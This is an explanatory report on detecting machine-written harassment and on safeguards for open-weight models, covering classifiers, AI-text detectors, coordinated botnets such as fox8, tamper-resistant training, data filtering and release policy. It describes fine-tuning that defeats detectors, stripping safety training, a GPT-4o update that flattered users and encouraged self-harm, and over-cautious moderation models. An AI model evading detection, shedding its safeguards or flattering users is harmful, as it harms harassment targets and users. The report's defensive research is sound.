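Low engagement is a sign of failure for some attacks but not others. A smear against a politician works only if voters believe it, so a cartoon with 108 views has almost certainly failed. A false accusation against a teacher may need only the head of the school to read it. Threats sent directly to someone need no audience, so likes and shares don't measure whether they worked. Platforms can judge this better because they can often tell which messages a target opened and whether the target went quiet afterwards.

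## How platforms detect machine-written abuse

Platforms can look for a machine-run harassment campaign in three ways. They can use an abuse classifier to assess a message's content, an AI-text detector to estimate whether a model wrote it, and coordination detection to look for accounts that act together.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse classifier | One message, sometimes with the message it answers | A score for how abusive it is | Flags harmless messages and misses threats that contain no abusive words |
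| AI-text detector | One message, or many from the same account | A score for how likely it is that a model wrote it | Often does little better than guessing on short posts |
| Coordination detection | Accounts' timing, creation dates, shared content and connections | Groups of accounts that probably act together | Confuses real crowds with organised ones and misses small groups |

### Abuse classifiers

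Checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). Platforms tend to run small, fast classifiers first, save language models for ambiguous cases such as sarcasm, and have people review what the software flags.

Developers trained most of the fast classifiers on abuse written by people, so the classifiers might not recognise abuse written by a model. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 7,838 texts that six language models had written about 34 groups, such as religions and nationalities. Three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand and judged 3,641 of them hateful.

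The best classifier caught 81% of the hateful texts, and 89% of the texts it flagged were hateful. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 90%, but only 81% of its flags were right. Researchers often combine recall, R (the share of abuse caught), and precision, P (the share of flags that are right), into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). A perfect classifier scores 1. The eight classifiers had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.86, averaged over hateful and harmless texts.

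All eight classifiers did worse on posts written by people than on texts written by models. Perspective, a widely used Google classifier, scored 0.82 on the models' texts and 0.68 on the human posts. Having a model write the abuse therefore doesn't seem to make it harder for these classifiers to detect.

Perspective's score fell from 0.88 on texts by GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on texts by GPT-4. Much of that drop came from false alarms. Perspective correctly passed 46% of GPT-4's harmless texts, down from 82% for GPT-3.5. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. The lower score is therefore not evidence that Perspective missed more of GPT-4's abuse.

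Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, confirmed most of its findings and added newer models. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS produced no hate speech, even though two-thirds of the requests used wording meant to get round safety training. A small open-weight model from Mistral produced hate speech in 1,253 of 1,836 responses. Someone who wanted hate speech would have little reason to fine-tune GPT-OSS, because Mistral's model produces it without fine-tuning.

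The replication also shows how much a classifier's results depend on its threshold, the score above which it flags a text. With the thresholds that Becker and colleagues chose, Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, of which 508 were harmless, including one that said gay people are awesome. The problem did not appear in the original study's results, and Becker and colleagues attribute it to their own thresholds.

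Both studies found that classifiers do much worse when someone deliberately reworks abuse to get past them. They also tested the classifiers on hatred of groups, which is easier to recognise than a campaign against one person. A message containing only the target's home address has no abusive words, and a classifier that processes one message at a time can't detect that the sender has written forty others.

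### Language models as moderators

Language models can take more context into account, but many flag text that people don't consider abusive. Kath and colleagues cite research in which some models flagged too little abuse, while others, including GPT-3.5, flagged too much, apparently because their safety training had made them cautious. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label the original study's texts, and its labels matched the human labels 86% of the time. It labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless.

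The word "you" is one source of false alarms. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they". All seven models in the study had this bias, and showing Haiku the previous comment did not eliminate it.

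Abusers address their targets as "you", but the word is also common in harmless replies. It appeared in 23% of harmless comments that opened a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. A model that treats "you" as a sign of abuse will raise most of its false alarms in long exchanges, where a target may be answering back. It could flag the target's own replies, which would help operators like those who provoked Hui Bo and then reported him. The problem is becoming more urgent because Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Yue and Vance expect language models to replace it in research.

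Models can also misjudge whom a message attacks, which matters because harassment targets a particular victim. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online arguments about AI, compared a model's labels with human labels. Both sets marked the same 88 posts as toxic, but they gave different targets for 30 of them. Many of these differences involved vague categories, but in five posts the model confused supporters of AI with opponents, mostly because the post described one side while attacking the other. In a harassment case, the same mistake could get someone who defends the victim labeled as an attacker.

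### Why short posts are hard to trace to a model

Some AI-text detectors measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to use likelier words than people do. Others learn the difference from labelled examples. Both kinds rely on many weak clues, and a short message contains few.

If every word supplies a little independent evidence, the total evidence grows in proportion to the number of words, n, while random variation grows only with √n. The gap between human and machine text, measured in standard deviations, therefore grows with √n. If the gap is 2 at 100 words, it is 2 × √(10/100), or about 0.63, at ten words. Given one human text and one machine text, the detector would correctly identify the machine text 92% of the time at 100 words but only 67% of the time at ten.

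Researchers call this probability the AUC and usually write it as a decimal, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Real words are not independent, but experiments also suggest that longer text is easier to detect. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) found that a well-known detector had an AUC of 0.62 on posts of up to 50 characters and 0.78 on those over 150.

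The best commercial detectors do very well on longer text from unmodified models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that two of them classified 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including AI-written Reddit posts, without a mistake. One of the two works best on full sentences and more than 100 words, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), but most insults are shorter.

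### How fine-tuning affects detection

Fine-tuning can make machine-written text much harder to detect. For *When Detection Fails* (2025), Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko had four models write tweets on controversial subjects such as abortion and Brexit, before and after fine-tuning them to write like Twitter users. The fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 per model. Half of the tweets in each test were human, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

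| Model | Detector trained on that model's tweets: before and after fine-tuning | Commercial detector, used as sold: before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (open-weight) | 99.0%, 83.8% | 82.2%, 49.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (open-weight) | 99.2%, 80.3% | 91.2%, 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (hosted) | 99.7%, 74.1% | 97.1%, 49.9% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 99.9%, 71.6% | 94.5%, 49.4% |

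The trained detectors had learned from tweets by the same model they were meant to detect, an advantage a platform would rarely have. Detectors trained on unmodified models were right only 50% to 56% of the time on the fine-tuned ones. People did no better, correctly classifying 61% of tweets when the AI ones came from the original GPT-4o and 54% when they came from the fine-tuned version.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) only appears to contradict this, because its classifiers had learned from the output of the models they were judging. Pagan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The classifiers still recognised the models' replies with 70–80% accuracy after the researchers had tried to make the replies more realistic. Dawkins and colleagues found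 similar accuracy, 72–84%, under the same conditions. The two studies differ mainly in how much they assume the defender knows.

Findings differ on how fine-tuning affects detection. Pagan and colleagues found that it made some models harder to recognise and others easier. The toxicity of replies also helped to distinguish the models from people, but these models were imitating ordinary users, so toxicity may not help to detect a model made to write abuse.

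These findings don't show that an uncensored model is harder to detect than the original. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned their models for style, but removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily change how it writes. A harasser who downloads an uncensored model may therefore get text that looks just as artificial as the original model's. The hardest tweets to detect came from GPT-4o, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, where the company could keep records.

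*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) reports even worse results for short posts about disasters, generated with a fine-tuned open-weight model. Fourteen detector set-ups had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52. Retraining another detector on disaster posts raised its AUC from 0.52 to 0.82, but the detector had probably learned some quirks of how the researchers built their dataset, which may explain much of the improvement. A crude classifier using only seven surface features, such as length and hashtags, reached an AUC of 0.78 when comparing original human posts with factual AI ones.

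A provider can make its model's text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that software can check for. Zhou and Zhan point out that this requires the provider's cooperation and that editing may weaken the pattern. A harasser who runs an open-weight model at home has no reason to add a watermark, and no company has logs that could link a message to the request that produced it.

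### How many flags would be right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the abuse is rare. Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 replies (1%) are machine-written abuse, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the other replies. It would flag 9,000 replies correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so only about 31% of its flags would be right.

If π is the share of replies that are machine-written abuse, r the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

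πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With machine-written abuse at 0.1% of replies instead of 1%, the same detector would be right about 4% of the time.

The table applies some of Zhou and Zhan's results to the same million replies. The posts in their study were about disasters, so the table is only a rough guide to how the detectors would handle abuse.

| Detector | Share caught | Share of other replies wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
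|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Social media detector, retrained on disaster posts | 28.1% | 1.7% | 2,810 | 16,830 | 14% |
| The same detector as released | 39.0% | 37.8% | 3,900 | 374,220 | 1.0% |
| Set-up that caught most among the fourteen, at a strict threshold | 3.6% | 5.5% | 360 | 54,450 | 0.7% |

Picking replies at random would be right 1% of the time, which is better than the last detector in the table.

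For nine in ten of its flags to be right, the detector in the invented example could wrongly flag only about one human reply in a thousand. If a detector makes no mistakes on n human texts, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For the 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?*, that is 1.5%, fifteen times the limit. Showing that a detector meets the limit would take about 3,000 human texts without a mistake.

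The example also assumes that the detector can tell machine-written abuse from other machine-written text, which an AI-text detector can't do. Dawkins and colleagues point out that many people use AI for good reasons, such as writing in a language they don't know well. If another 50,000 of the million replies were harmless but machine-written, a detector that caught 90% of them would add 45,000 flags. Only about 12% of all flags would then be for machine-written abuse.

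Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of people more often than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector, designed for the 2019 model GPT-2, flagged 1.9% of posts by Reddit users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. The gap is small, but on a large platform four extra mistakes per thousand posts would affect many people.

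Checking for abuse first greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose that 50,000 of the million replies are abusive, including the 10,000 machine-written ones, and that an abuse classifier finds them all. An AI-text detector with the same error rates would then produce 9,000 correct flags and 800 false alarms, so 92% of its flags would be right. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. But most of the remaining false alarms would be abuse written by people, which the platform would want to remove anyway.

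### Coordinated accounts

A platform can also look at how accounts behave instead of what they write. Coordination detection connects accounts that have something unusual in common, such as posting the same link within minutes of each other, and then searches for tightly connected groups. Suppose one in 500 of a platform's active accounts was created in a particular week. If 500 accounts reply to a journalist one evening, about one should be from that week. If 60 are, chance is not a plausible explanation, though a news event that led many people to join that week might explain it.

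The fox8 botnet, from 2023, is an early example of this approach working. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, by Yang and Menczer, describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts replied to and reposted one another, promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites, and spread harmful comments. The AI-text detectors of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts, but their patterns of coordination exposed them.

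Text analysis can now identify fox8 accounts when it combines scores from multiple posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained new detectors on messages in which open-weight models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. On single fox8 posts, their best detector had an AUC of only 0.72, and existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62. When they averaged the scores of all the posts from each account, their best detector reached 0.99. Twenty posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97. Averaging helps because it combines evidence from many posts, just as a longer text gives a detector more evidence.

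Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that Fox8 was an easy test. The accounts used a 2023 model, and researchers had found them because some of their posts revealed that a chatbot had written them. A harasser's accounts may also send too few messages for averaging to help. If five hundred accounts send two insults each, no single account provides much evidence, and the platform has to work out that the accounts are connected before it can combine their posts.

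Trokhymovych and colleagues also warn that older methods, which look for signs such as very frequent or regular posting, don't work on sophisticated AI bots. Many of these methods judge one account at a time. Comparing accounts with each other should work better. Although more varied messages remove the evidence of copied text, neither they nor fine-tuning the model can change when the accounts were created or whom they all contacted.

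AI accounts may also leave traces in how they connect with other accounts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 AI agents on Chirper.ai, a social network without human users. Like people, the agents tended to follow others who posted similar things. But an unusually large number of them had between about 10 and 25 connections, and the network did not clearly have the short chains of acquaintance typical of human networks. These agents chose whom to follow, so accounts directed at one victim could show quite different patterns.

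Real crowds can look coordinated too. Hundreds of fans may attack a critic within an hour because they all saw the same post, and hundreds of friends may defend the critic just as quickly. A burst of similar messages isn't always enough to tell whether the accounts share an operator or just an opinion. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and the same caution makes sense when judging whether accounts are coordinated.

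### X's bot farm

In August 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American data centres. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, X didn't name the accounts or say what the rest had been doing. Darren Linvill, who co-wrote the study of the 2024 reply network, searched stored data from suspended accounts for a rare hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement.

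Linvill called the episode a "non-story" because no real people had seen the posts about data centres. Detection seems to have worked, though. X had suspended each account after two or three posts, probably before any could gain followers. Suspensions at that speed would be less comforting to the target of a harassment campaign, who might read two or three threats from each account before it disappeared.

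The case provides little evidence of how accurate X's detection is, because X did not publish error rates and outsiders can't count the fake accounts it missed or the real ones it suspended by mistake. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese data centre propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building more data centres. X's owner, Elon Musk, also runs companies that depend on them.

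Some of the posts belonged to the campaign that OpenAI had described in June, so the evidence that the operators had used ChatGPT came from OpenAI's records. If they had used a downloaded model instead, X could still have found the accounts but might never have learned that AI was involved.

### Whether it matters that a machine wrote the abuse

For most decisions about removing abuse, it probably doesn't matter whether a machine wrote it. X accused the data centre accounts of breaking its rules on authenticity, not of lying or using AI, and they would have broken those rules even if people had written every post. Platforms can also remove a threat regardless of who wrote it, and the same is true of posts from five hundred accounts that one operator runs to look like a crowd.

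Treating AI text as the offence would also catch people who use a chatbot to translate or correct their grammar, and miss abusers who write their own messages. Dawkins and colleagues argue that AI detection should aim to prevent a particular harm and be only one piece of evidence, alongside details of the accounts and their connections.

Knowing that a machine wrote the messages can still be useful. It may help investigators link accounts, or reassure a target who believes that hundreds of people hate them. It also matters when each message is within the rules. A hundred polite complaints to someone's employer may contain no abuse for a classifier to find, and if they come from a hundred email addresses, there may be few account signals either. The employer would want to know whether a hundred people had really complained, but if the messages came from a model fine-tuned for style, the text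 alone is unlikely to show this reliably.

Researchers have the greatest need to know which messages AI wrote, because without that they can't measure how much it adds to harassment. The available detectors are too inaccurate on short messages to tell them. If 1% of replies were machine-written, and a detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, researchers who counted its flags would estimate the share at almost 3%. They can correct for known error rates, but those rates change with every new model, and nobody can measure them for a model that its owner keeps private.

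### Private messages and several platforms

Much of the most frightening abuse arrives in private messages, where detection is weaker. When a messaging service uses end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company can't run an abuse classifier on the text on its own servers. It can still see some account activity, such as a new account contacting many strangers, and it can read messages that a recipient reports. But an account that writes to only one person may look normal, and other users can't report its messages because they never see them.

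The detection studies described here used public posts or text generated for an experiment. Private threats may be shorter and rely more on shared history. For example, a mention of the victim's daughter's school could be routine from a neighbour but terrifying from a stalker. Software on the recipient's phone could compare a new message with earlier ones without sending any of them to the company, but its assessment of what the sender meant would still be a guess.

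When a harassment campaign spans several platforms, each company has only part of the evidence. James Florence used at least 30 accounts on at least 15 websites against the professor, an average of about two per site. Two accounts are too few to stand out as a coordinated group, although all 30 together would be strong evidence of one. Companies could share information, but accounts may be hard to match because the same person can use a different name, email address and phone number on each service, and sharing private messages would create privacy problems.

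The target is often the only person who sees the whole campaign. A record of the dates, accounts and messages could show a moderator or the police a pattern that no single platform can see, but the target has to read and save the abuse to keep one.

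## Safeguards in the model and at the hosting site

A platform can act on abuse only after someone has sent it. The developers of open-weight models and the sites that host them could act earlier, but the developers' only chance is before release. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes every precaution before release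 more important.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Fine-tuning can undo ordinary safety training in minutes, so researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. One approach is to simulate the attack in advance. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a method of this kind called Patcher. The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples and record how much each parameter changes. If θ is the original set of parameters and δ is the set of changes, the altered copy is θ + δ. They then train the original to give safe answers both with and without those changes, by minimising

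αL(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L(θ)

Here L is small when the model gives the safe answers in the training examples, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the altered copy counts. After a certain number of steps, the researchers simulate a new attack on the improved model and repeat the process. Earlier methods simulated a new attack at every step, so including long attacks took too much computation.

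The researchers then attacked the finished model with three sets of harmful examples. The table shows the attack success rate on three safety tests, first with ordinary safety training and then with Patcher.

| Harmful examples used in the attack | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 56.0%, 18.2% | 38.8%, 18.1% | 58.6%, 26.5% |
| Set B | 70.4%, 37.1% | 29.8%, 18.8% | 66.6%, 47.8% |
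| Set C | 76.1%, 71.4% | 25.2%, 15.7% | 71.1%, 57.3% |

The paper's abstract reports reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8%, all for set A. With set C, the reduction on the first test was only about 6%. A developer can't know which examples an attacker will choose, so the weaker results are the better guide to what Patcher would achieve after release. The main tests also used a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Three earlier defences tested against set A did worse than ordinary safety training.

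*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) both report that independent tests have broken several defences of this general kind.

Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service have more options. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) proposes first making the model's refusals more stable, and then giving less weight to any of the customer's training examples that look harmful. In the paper's experiments, this kept the model safer without making it worse at the customer's legitimate task. But the second step works only if the company runs the training, because anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model decides how much each example counts.

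### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. They tried to remove a fairly harmless stand-in for biology that could help someone make a weapon.

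The researchers first searched every document for a list of technical terms, and more than 90% of the documents passed. The rest could go to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples to separate worrying biology from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents. The whole two-stage process used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

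The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on the removed material for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It reports a similar result for models trained on proteins instead of text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others.

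Filtering lasts longer because someone fine-tuning the model has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas removing a model's refusals uncovers knowledge it already has. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, and Casper and colleagues say that an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training material would probably be harder. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from a research collection that cost more than $200,000 to make.

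### Why harassment is a hard case

Data for training a model to harass people costs almost nothing. Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on posts from a public message board, and Padhi and colleagues based their training conversations on real abuse from Twitter and Instagram. Even if filtering removed a model's ability to write abuse, a harasser could restore it cheaply.

Filtering training data probably wouldn't remove a model's ability to produce harassment. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge (precise facts that come from a small number of documents) from propensities (general tendencies, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests). They suspect that filtering works well only for knowledge. To check this, they examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than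 models trained on unfiltered data.

Casper and colleagues agree, as do Bengio and colleagues, who say that filtering may do more to prevent help with weapons than offensive text. But Stephen Casper worked on all three documents, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Harassment is harder to filter out of training data than instructions for growing a virus. Those instructions use terms that rarely appear elsewhere, whereas a frightening message may contain only a street name and a time of day. A model that learns to write dialogue, complaints and break-up letters also learns most of what it needs to write cruel messages. Filtering out all of that text would leave a model that people wouldn't want to use.

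Some parts of a harassment campaign depend on particular facts, such as where the target lives, but a harasser can put those facts in the request, or an AI agent can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information could still use that information when it appeared in the text they were given. Similarly, removing personal details from the training data would not stop a model from using an address it had just found online.

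Filtering out abuse also removes text that is not abusive, such as court judgments, news reports about harassment and victims' accounts that quote what the abuser wrote. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites two studies in which removing toxic text also marginalised minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other difficulties, including the many languages on the web, cultural bias in moderation, and text that is harmful in one context but harmless in another.

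Filtering training data may work better for image models, although O'Brien and colleagues tested only text. An image model has to learn what a naked body looks like from pictures, so removing those pictures might weaken its ability to produce fake nudes. However, pornography for fine-tuning is as easy to find as insults, and people have already shared many models fine-tuned on it. Filtering also can't remove a target's likeness, because the harasser supplies the photographs.

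### What a model loses when it never sees abuse

A model trained on little abusive text is also worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues removed toxic text from two large collections before training models on them. In both cases the models produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it. Platforms and researchers increasingly rely on language models to identify abuse, so filtering out toxic text may make a model less useful for protecting people.

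Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same amount of clean web text, plus 4chan posts that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxicity.

In Li and colleagues' explanation, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions inside the model. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The overlap between two directions v₁ and v₂, each of length 1, is |v₁ · v₂|, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept.

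Researchers built a toy model that represented 12 concepts in four dimensions. Even in the best possible arrangement, at least one pair must overlap by √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in a real model's training data, it may be entangled with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it could also damage something useful.

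The next table compares a model trained only on clean text with one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. It rates the toxicity of their writing from 0 to 100, with and without various treatments. Steering means adjusting the numbers inside the model while it writes.

| Treatment | Clean text only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
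| Further training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic without treatment, but less toxic than the other model after every treatment. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

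For a hosted model, these results favour keeping some toxic text in the training data, because the provider can keep the treatment in place. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it can leave out the instruction and the steering, and can undo the further training. A harasser would then have an untreated model that scores about eight points higher for toxicity than the untreated model trained on clean text, which still scored 41.4. Clean data would therefore hinder a harasser only a little, while making the model a worse moderator for everyone else. These models were very small by current standards, and the tests measured toxicity towards groups or in general, not abuse of a particular person.

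### Testing a misused version before release

A developer can test how dangerous an altered model would be by altering it before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-OSS was fine-tuned, before OpenAI released it, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it was not far ahead of them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-OSS.

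Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, GPT-OSS, whose developer has reported testing before release how the model behaves with its safety training removed. Developers who skip this test know only how their model behaves with that training intact, and someone may remove it within a week of release.

Wallace and colleagues did not test for harassment, and current guidance gives developers little reason to. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends testing deliberately misused versions of a model and suspending release if it crosses certain red lines. These cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control over AI, but not harassment of individuals.

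The framework also applies only to models close to the most capable ones available, and recommends lighter measures for the rest. This makes sense for weapons, where the danger grows with a model's abilities. But the Llama model that persistently produced harassing messages in the experiment by Padhi and colleagues had only 8 billion parameters and was far less capable than the leading models even when it was new.

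A harassment test would not be difficult to run. A developer could repeat that experiment on its own model before and after fine-tuning, and on models that are already public for comparison. For text, the new model would probably add little to what harassers can already download. A test would be more informative for image models that can generate a nude image of someone from a single photograph, and for agents that could keep up a campaign for weeks without supervision, because older open-weight models may not do these things well.

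Such tests could also show which developers take more care, but one developer's precautions don't protect people from a harasser who can download a more compliant model.

### What the hosting sites allow

The main sites treat likeness models more strictly than uncensored text models. When Civitai announced its ban on likeness models in May 2025, payment companies were pressing it over sexual content. A site that depends on card payments has to take such pressure seriously, even if no law requires the change. Thousands of text models remain available under names that clearly indicate their lack of safety training.

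The difference has a reasonable basis. A likeness model depicts a particular person, who can object to it and whom a site can often identify from the model's name and sample pictures. An uncensored text model has no particular victim until someone uses it to harass a person.

Rules are also hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues say that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find the models that break their rules, because the models are so numerous and varied and new ones appear constantly. Testing what each one can do would take a great deal of computing. Searching names and descriptions takes much less, but it finds only the models whose uploaders describe them honestly.

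Researchers are developing better ways to trace a model's origin, which might let a hosting site recognise a modified copy of a model it had removed, even under a new name. Some tools can identify which model another one descends from using only the parameters, and others can test whether two models were trained separately. A developer can also build an identifying mark into a model's parameters, although it is difficult to make one that is both unnoticeable and hard to remove. These tools would not help a site decide which models to remove.

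Private people benefit least from a ban on likeness models. A moderator will recognise an actress but cannot tell that a model with an invented name depicts somebody's former colleague. The site would need a complaint from the person depicted, who may never learn that the model exists.

### What removal achieves

Casper and colleagues point out that far fewer people can easily reach a model once a site stops offering it, but nobody can stop existing copies from spreading. The Civitai ban removed the main public collection, but part of it soon resurfaced on Hugging Face.

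Removing ready-made uncensored versions hinders some harassers more than others. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides potential misusers of a model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Removal mainly affects the ordinary users, who probably include most people with a grudge against one person.

Inconvenience seems to have deterred would-be harassers before models became easy to install at home, and removing a model from a hosting site restores some of that inconvenience. Someone acting on impulse may give up after a failed search, but a stalker who has pursued the same woman for years will probably keep looking. Removal doesn't affect anyone who has already downloaded the model.

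Quick removal matters more for likeness models than for uncensored text models. Each likeness model can be used to harm one particular person, so removing it within a day, before many people have found it, may spare that person much of the harm. Uncensored text models are largely interchangeable, so a site would have to remove nearly all of them to make a difference, and that would also take them away from the many people who use them harmlessly.

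### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives developers of open-weight models lighter duties. Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and details of its design.

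The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the parameters are public. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

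Systemic risk means harm on a large scale, so the abuse of one person would hardly qualify, though a model that made such abuse much more common across Europe might. The threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations also exempts most of the models a harasser would want, because small models that run on a laptop usually take far fewer to train.

People who modify a model can also take on a developer's duties, but only if the change is substantial. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safety training takes far less. Someone who publishes an uncensored version therefore normally has no duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, and neither does someone who alters a model at home and never shares it.

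A lower threshold would mostly affect legitimate users such as hospitals, universities and small companies, which routinely fine-tune models, usually with little computing power. Many of them would have to comply or stop. Regulators would have a much harder time finding someone who uploads an uncensored model anonymously.

### The dispute over open release

Open release has benefits that hosted models cannot fully provide. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open-weight model, and researchers can study how it works inside. Organisations can run it without sending private data to another company, and people can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. Open release also leaves a handful of companies with less control over who may use AI and for what. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes most of these benefits at length before discussing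 the risks.

Open-weight models also benefit the targets of harassment. Researchers used them in nearly all the experiments on model-generated harassment, and in many of those on detecting machine-written abuse, because they could alter the models freely and repeat each other's work. A small platform can adapt an open-weight model to its users' slang. A target could run one at home to sort hundreds of messages without reading them all or giving a company access to private correspondence.

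The argument for limiting release begins with the fact that it can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a model private can still publish it later. Release also makes the model available to everyone, so the developer can't provide it to hospitals while withholding it from stalkers. If the model proves more harmful than expected, the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. The model's usefulness to a university laboratory does little for a woman whose face appears in fake pornography made with it.

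Staged release is one option between the two positions. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, according to the framework, because it could be used for harm as well as good. Selected security organisations tested it first. The company then offered wider access through a hosted service, and published the parameters only after finishing its safety tests. Casper and colleagues also favour staged release, because a developer can watch for unexpected misuse while it still controls the model.

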